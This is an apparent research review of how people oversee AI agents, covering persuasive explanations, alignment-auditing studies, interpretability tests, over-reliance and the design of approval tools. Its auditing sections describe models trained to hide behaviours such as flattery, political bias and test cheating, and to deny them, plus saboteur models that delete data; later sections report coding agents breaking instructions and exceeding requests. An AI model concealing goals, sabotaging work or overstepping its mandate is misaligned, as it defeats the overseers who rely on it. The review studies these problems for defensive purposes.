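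Few studies have directly tested Bansal and colleagues' idea that regular errors are easier to supervise. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, describes the use of the mental model concept as fragmented. The idea is plausible for language models, but the evidence for it comes mostly from simple games.

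### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

People who can't predict where a model fails might still catch individual mistakes by reading its explanations, depending on what those explanations help them do. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes between helping someone predict what the model will do in other cases and helping them judge whether a given answer is correct. A worked proof helps people judge the answer but is usually little help in predicting where the model will fail next.

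An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which people accept or reject answers to yes-or-no questions. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, while the informative one raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones.

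| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions if the AI is right 60% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 20% | 56% | 77% |
| Informative | 80% | 60% | 72% | 79% |

The persuasive explanation improves the overall score in both cases, because the AI is right more often than not. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the persuasive and informative explanations lead to almost the same score, but people catch three times as many errors with the informative one. Studies that report only the accuracy of people's decisions can therefore miss differences in how many of the AI's errors people catch, which is what matters most to a supervisor.

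Several experiments have found that explanations can persuade people to accept an AI's answers without helping them judge which answers are correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not verify the model's answers. Some saw its reasoning trace, the text it produces on the way to an answer. Others saw a summary of the trace or an explanation written afterwards. Traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Only a "dual explanation", which presents the cases for and against an answer together, improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

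*Justified or Just Convincing?* cites three earlier studies that also found more agreement regardless of correctness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research by Danry and colleagues that found deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. This matters for oversight because an agent pursuing something its user did not want could also produce a good explanation. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode for a similar reason.

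But explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer, others also saw its probabilities, and others saw an explanation written by an expert or by a language model.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
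|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both columns, so they did more than persuade. The figures are consistent only if the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, which is also what someone who always agreed with it would have scored. Only the people with language model explanations did better than that.

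The most likely reason for the different results is that LSAT readers can check each step of an explanation against the passage and the possible answers in front of them. In the study of false trust, people had nothing to check against. Fok and Weld, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, argue that explanations seldom help people and AI together do better than either alone, because they don't help people verify the answer. But people in the LSAT study could have checked the expert explanations too and gained much less from them, so the way an explanation is written seems to matter as well.

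This distinction suggests that an approval request for a script should list the files it will delete, so that the user can compare the list with what they wanted. The user can only believe or doubt an explanation such as "This script prepares the project for testing".

### Tools that look for hidden behaviour

Some errors never appear in an explanation, because a model can behave badly in situations that its users haven't seen. AI companies look for such behaviour through alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for hidden or unintended tendencies. To test the investigators' tools, researchers play auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another group tries to find it. In an early game, three of four human teams found a hidden goal.

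People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly reveal a model's internal processing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. It often became fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were essential to winning. But it developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. Most people who supervise an AI product also have no access to its training data.

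*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools on many more models. The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that cheats to pass tests. They also trained each copy not to admit its behaviour. They taught each behaviour in two ways and concealment in two ways, which produced 56 models.

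The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the investigator does with it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chats with the model | 35.5% |
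| Text completion | Gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | About 35% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second AI model writes many varied texts and returns all the results | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
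| Petri transcripts | Reads conversations in which another auditing agent tested the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal signals to push it towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's written output. One of them, user sampling, exposed a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When asked to write the user's part, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated them. Using this tool with a helper, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat.

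Other tools read the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder splits these numbers into thousands of features, each of which ideally represents one concept and gets a short label. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about the activations in ordinary language. The logit lens converts intermediate activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.

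On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools of all kinds did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model that really hides something, so the average across all 56 models may be too optimistic.

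### Having a tool and benefiting from it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence but did not help the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it, much as most people with multi-grip prosthetic hands don't use the extra grips. When a helper model wrote the prompts, the success rate rose from about 35% to 58%.

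Other tools drew the investigator away from methods that already worked. Investigators that read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as investigators without them. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. Investigators found one hidden behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 37 of 64 with the summaries. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

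Investigators also missed evidence they already had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

These investigators were AI models, so the results don't directly show what people would do with the same tools. A small model may miss a clue that an experienced researcher would follow, though Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that its agents sometimes struggled in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors.

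In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, scored them, and wrote a summary report. A human researcher had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

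On its own, the automated report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its scores for individual conversations, but the overall summary left it out and the averages hid it. For example, if ten of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average rises by less than 0.03. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

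The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and some saboteurs' intentions were visible in their written reasoning. One expert did the auditing, and nobody tried the task without the automated auditor, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the tool helped.

### Testing a partial view

A summary that leaves out the sabotage illustrates a more general objection to oversight tools. A large model is complicated, so a view simple enough for a person to read may omit something important or show a pattern that isn't there, and the person would then be supervising the simplified view instead of the model.

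Tests of sparse autoencoders give this objection some support. Researchers can't check the autoencoders against the true concepts in a language model, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead built artificial data with features they had chosen themselves, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

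In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. The task was to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

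The probe ranked a harmful prompt from the new set above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single feature from the autoencoder did worse. Combinations of five or more features almost matched the probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind on new ones, although the team had expected the readable features to generalise better. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

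The autoencoder still helped the same team find a flaw in its data. One of the autoencoder's best features for detecting harm was responding to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers cleaned up the data, which also made the probe's success more trustworthy. They note that simpler methods might have found the flaw too.

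Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed part of their interpretation. He argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts might not beat a probe at this task, so the result is weak evidence of how well an autoencoder represents concepts. He also doubted that a complete and exact account of a model would be much more useful than an approximate one, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. Smith and colleagues accept that a decent approximation could be enough to find out, for example, whether a model is deceiving people.

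Both sides therefore agree that a view need not be complete, so we can test it by what people can do with it, without first settling whether it is a true picture. Researchers tested the tones they added to a prosthetic hand's controls in a similar way, by counting unbroken blocks.

Karvonen, Marks and colleagues ran such a test on interpretability tools. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min", would change the model's behaviour. The researchers had already made every edit and measured the result. They counted a claim as true if the frequency of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed by no more than 15. The false claims were hypotheses that the investigator had thought worth testing, so the predictor could not dismiss them as silly.

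Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also consult, up to five times per claim, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even after the team had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

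The predictors used what they saw. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But other outputs were misleading or left out what mattered. The tools usually showed both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder stated the cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

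This negative result differs from some of the auditing games, where activation-reading tools helped. The difference may come from how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly to have one odd behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that arose by itself. A tool that finds planted behaviours could therefore do less well on ordinary ones.

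Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the tools are useful. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools might do better on complicated ones, such as a model deliberately writing code to fool a grader. Companies also use the tools to suggest what a model believed when it acted. For example, an audit might report that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it considered the bypass illegitimate, and the tools failed to improve predictions of that kind. They recommend treating claims that a belief caused an action as suggestive evidence.

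Their test gave the predictor read-only access because anyone who can run the model can change the prompt and see what happens, without having to predict it. A full investigation done this way cost about one or two dollars with a strong AI model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Changing the prompt and rerunning the model is often a better way to find the cause of a mistake in writing or code than reading the model's activations. This is harder when an agent has already deleted a folder or sent an email, because the investigator first has to build a safe copy of the situation in which it acted.

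## Over-reliance: why people may keep a tool they should question

When a prosthetic hand opens at the wrong moment, its wearer sees the cup fall and has to clean up the spill. A programmer who approves a harmful command may learn of the damage weeks later or never, and the harm may fall on a colleague or customer. The programmer may also be unable to drop the tool, because an employer can require a person to approve every change. They can then abandon it only by approving changes without looking. Such approval is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output or action when one should have questioned it.

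A small calculation shows how much it matters who pays. Suppose that reading a request carefully takes $t$ seconds, that a fraction $h$ of requests is harmful, that careful reading catches a share $s$ of these, and that each harmful action takes $c$ seconds to put right. If the supervisor bears a fraction $b$ of that cost, careful reading saves her more time than it takes only when

$$b\,h\,s\,c > t$$

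Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they judged every one, and they blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. Suppose a supervisor reads at the same speed and blocks the same share of harmful actions, 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful, and each harmful action takes an hour to repair. If she does all the repairs, careful reading saves her an average of 10.8 seconds of repair time per request, more than the eight seconds it takes. If a colleague does half of them, it saves her only 5.4 seconds. She then gains time by not reading, although she and her colleague together lose time.

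For a prosthesis wearer, $b$ is close to 1. Most supervisors care about harm to other people, but harm they never hear about can't influence them, so hidden failures have the same effect as a low $b$.

### Misuse and disuse

Nearly all the prosthesis research concerns people who use a device too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treated underuse as one of several problems in their review of how people work with automated systems. The table gives examples of their terms applied to AI agents.

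| Term | Meaning | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People choose to turn automation on or off | A programmer lets an agent run freely on a practice project |
| Misuse | People rely on automation too much, and so miss its failures or make biased decisions | A programmer approves a deletion because the agent has always been right before |
| Disuse | People neglect automation or use it too little | A programmer ignores a monitor after too many false alarms |
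| Abuse | Designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how it affects people's performance | A company adds an approval step without checking whether anyone can judge the requests |

Both misuse and disuse of automation can do harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them.

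Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the event they are meant to detect is. Someone who approves requests without reading them is both neglecting the approval request (disuse) and relying too much on the agent (misuse). Telling this person to trust AI less, or to trust their tools more, would address only half of the problem.

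Parasuraman and Riley point out that when designers automate whatever they can, the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. This practice, which they call abuse, can lead operators to rely on automation too much or too little.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the role that automation leaves to human operators in process plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

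Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by the time anyone has to take over, so the job needs more skill than normal operation did. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators of automated plants at the time were relying on what they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

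Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Watching is difficult too. Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Users can likewise click "allow" without considering what they are approving.

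Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the system. A plant often uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, so the operator can't check each decision and can only ask whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI system may behave differently when people are watching it, so a predictable display does not prove that the system is predictable.

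Some operators refused this role. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

The final irony in Bainbridge's paper is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms at least give operators practice. As an AI agent improves, its supervisor sees fewer failures and has fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

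*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, applies Bainbridge's argument to present-day AI. Its example is China Airlines Flight 006, which fell 30,000 feet in 1985 after reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation. Studies have also found that drivers using adaptive cruise control respond more slowly to hazards. The article acknowledges that researchers understand very little about how handing over parts of a job to AI affects people's thinking skills. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) does cite medical research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it.

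A programmer can often stop an agent and spend an afternoon finding out what it did, while a pilot has only seconds or minutes to take over, so the comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in this respect. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and much work on a computer meets that condition. Stopping the agent gives the supervisor time to take over, but someone still has to notice that it needs stopping.

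### How often people accept wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an unreliable AI when nobody tells them the right answers. Psychology students first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer.

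In the first four conversations, the advisor always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, depending on the student's group. Two of the experiments also had a group whose advisor was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor disagreed with the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

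| Final question | Told the right answers? | Switched, if the advisor had been right four times | Switched, if it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed an advisor that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the last two rows, the advisor was always wrong on the final question, and students were initially 95% confident on average in the right answer.

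The students with feedback were in roughly the position of a prosthesis wearer who sees every dropped cup, but they still learned imperfectly. On questions they were unsure about, 61% switched even after four exposed mistakes, when the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. These students also couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong. On a seven-point scale, those with the always-wrong advisor rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. A supervisor would respond very differently to a careless agent and a deceptive one.

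The setting exaggerates the danger in some ways. Ordinary assistants don't have instructions to argue for wrong answers, and the students lost nothing by being wrong. Hints in which the AI only named an answer were much less persuasive than conversations (17% against 42%).

People also follow bad advice they have chosen to ask for. Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Two-thirds could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer on others. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time.

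That figure overstates the harm, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. Shaw and Nave's accuracy figures also avoid it, because they include people without the assistant, who solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so right advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14.

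In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Those participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI advice declined 44% of the time, and those who could ask for it declined 3% of the time.

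Paying ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. With a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with access to the AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without it declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when the advice appeared unrequested. These results don't show how often AI generally misleads people, since the questions were chosen to make the model fail, and newer models answered many of them correctly. But "I don't know" is often the most useful thing a supervisor can say about a request, because the request then goes to someone who does know.

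### Whether people and AI do better together

Over-reliance is only one way a person and an AI can work badly together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better.

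Most of those experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer research has not confirmed that improvement. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies.

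Individual studies do find that people working with AI can outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with an AI's recommendations scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working alone. Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pessimistic average comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. In Jones and colleagues' study, students learned to discount a bad advisor only when they had feedback, which supports that argument.

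If people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they must, on balance, be rejecting good advice or adding mistakes. The average result is therefore partly evidence of disuse. As in the studies of explanations, average accuracy is also a poor measure of how many of the AI's errors people caught.

### Making people stop and think

Several researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by slowing people down with cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

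Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for them, make their own choice first, or click a button to see them. These three interventions worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to pause, choose first or ask | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
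| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The interventions reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with an intervention and 72% without one. So the interventions seem to have made people a little more likely to reject good advice too. That trade is worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than unnecessary doubts, as they often do in oversight.

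The evidence that participants disliked the interventions is weaker than it often appears in later accounts, such as *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a 2025 news article in the same computing magazine. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at an average of 3.62 with an intervention and 3.78 without, a difference that could be chance. They did find the systems with interventions more complex. The clearer result is a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because people who trust an AI follow it more, whatever the design.

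The kind of interruption can affect how much people over-rely on a tool. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task, much as Claude Code users review its plans before work begins. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Asking both kinds of question worked less well, so more friction does not necessarily make people more careful.

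In Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people did short writing tasks with six chatbots designed to be awkward to use. One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard. All six took more time and effort than an ordinary chatbot and made people feel more ownership of what they wrote. The extra effort helped when it went into the writing, but got in the way when it went into managing the interface. Chen and Gero did not test whether people caught more errors.

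### Why users' preferences are a poor guide

A prosthesis wearer can base a preference between two hands on hundreds of grips a day, and sees the result of each one. The preference also depends on comfort, weight and looks, which the wearer is the best person to judge. A supervisor can judge whether an oversight tool is pleasant and quick, but can't easily judge how many harmful actions it let through. The tool that supervisors prefer could therefore be one that almost never interrupts them, whether or not it catches anything.

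Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study rated the questions about changing a step as more helpful than the questions about assumptions, although the questions about assumptions did more to reduce over-reliance.

Users' confidence is no better a guide. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments without payment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people could consult the AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Shaw and Nave's participants were also more confident with the assistant than without it (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

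When people are free to stop using a tool, their preferences still affect whether they keep it. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may accept interruptions, but that in routine decisions "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". This is an expert's opinion, not a measured abandonment rate, and the ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' study suggest that users' dislike of such demands can be mild.

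Making people do extra work can also increase their reliance on AI after the requirement ends. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not protect the quality of their work from the AI's errors, and people relied on the AI more once the requirement no longer applied, possibly to recover from the effort. The paper recommends asking for a first answer only when the AI shows low confidence, which would save people work but leave them unprotected when the AI is confident and wrong.

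## Designing and testing an AI oversight tool that people will use

An oversight tool fails if people stop using it or keep using it without catching more errors. The causes of abandonment and over-reliance suggest seven requirements for avoiding both, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Requirement | Where the evidence comes from | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Few unrequested actions | Prostheses; surveys and logs of AI agents | Fairly good that they make a device harder to control, weak that they make people abandon it |
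| Visible underlying signals | Prosthetic hands worn by people with intact arms; AI explanations | Mixed: tones improved grasping, but some AI explanations only made people more trusting |
| Low effort per use | Prostheses, insulin pumps, AI approval requests | Fairly good that effort reduces use, but some effort also helps people catch errors |
| A fast way to stop or take over | Robot arms, forecasting experiments, AI agent logs | Moderate, mostly from small or short studies |
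| Few and accurate alerts | Insulin pumps, hospital software, AI approval requests | Fairly good that people ignore frequent alerts, but few studies changed only the alerts |
| Stable behaviour across updates | Simple games with an AI adviser | Limited, with little testing on language models |
| A simple fallback | Spare prostheses, insulin pumps, process plants | Weak, mostly inferred from what people already do |

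In an invented example of how the requirements apply, a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers restore deleted wish lists. The work involves the database, the server and the web page. Every action the agent takes on the shop's systems goes through the oversight tool.

### Keeping the agent within the request

Before the agent starts, the tool lists the files and database tables the request seems to need and the actions that are off limits, such as emailing customers. The programmer can edit both lists. If the agent later tries to change a file that isn't listed, such as the payment code, the tool blocks the change and asks the programmer whether to add the file.

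Agents often overstep. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 10% it had gone beyond the request. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for.

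One common form of overreach is changing code when the programmer only asked a question about it. If the programmer asks why wish lists load slowly, for example, the agent may rewrite the code that loads them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts this as an unrequested action, because a programmer who asks for a diagnosis is still deciding whether to change anything. The tool can therefore treat a question as permission to read files but not to edit them.

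Because agents break explicit instructions, the tool has to enforce the limits itself instead of passing them to the agent as text. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that works this way. If a developer writes a rule against changing the live system's settings, ordinary software blocks those changes whatever the language model outputs.

The size of a change is a poor sign of overreach. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the same problem. Outside test files the ratio was only 1.09, and on average about 11% of the units of code in an agent's change were unnecessary. A tool that warned about every large change would mostly raise false alarms, while a warning about a file outside the agreed list relates directly to what the programmer asked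 for.

### Stopping, taking over and undoing

The programmer can press a stop button to halt the agent before its next action. She can also undo each change separately, so she can reject the new web page and keep the database work.

Undo probably matters more than the stop button. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%, so they dealt with most problems after the agent had finished a piece of work. Tang and colleagues could see how a problem ended in only 9% of episodes. Developers took over the work themselves in 5.5% of those, but the share was 13.3% when the agent had gone beyond the request. They suggest that clicking undo is easier than explaining to an agent what to put back.

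The tool has to ask the user before the AI takes an action that can't be undone. In Tang and colleagues' data, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In five of those 11, the damage was outside the project, its code and the developer's own setup. The true number may be higher, because the researchers saw only problems that developers complained about. The AI model that graded the damage agreed with human experts in only 64% of a test sample.

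Technical support for undoing an agent's actions is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running and remember past work, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. Fewer still offered a way to reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

In the example, the agent can restore a database table from a copy, but nobody can recall an email to 40,000 customers. The tool marks the email as irreversible and holds it until someone approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an action not benefit from approving it. The shop could therefore send the request to whoever handles customer complaints instead of to a programmer with a deadline.

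### Showing what the agent relied on

The tool also shows the agent's plan before work begins and marks the assumptions in it. For example, the agent might assume that the shop keeps deleted wish lists for 30 days, and the tool would link to the file the agent based this on. The programmer can reject the assumption, edit that step of the plan or add a test that the finished work must pass.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, built a tool much like this and compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with each kind of tool.

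| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Sense of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

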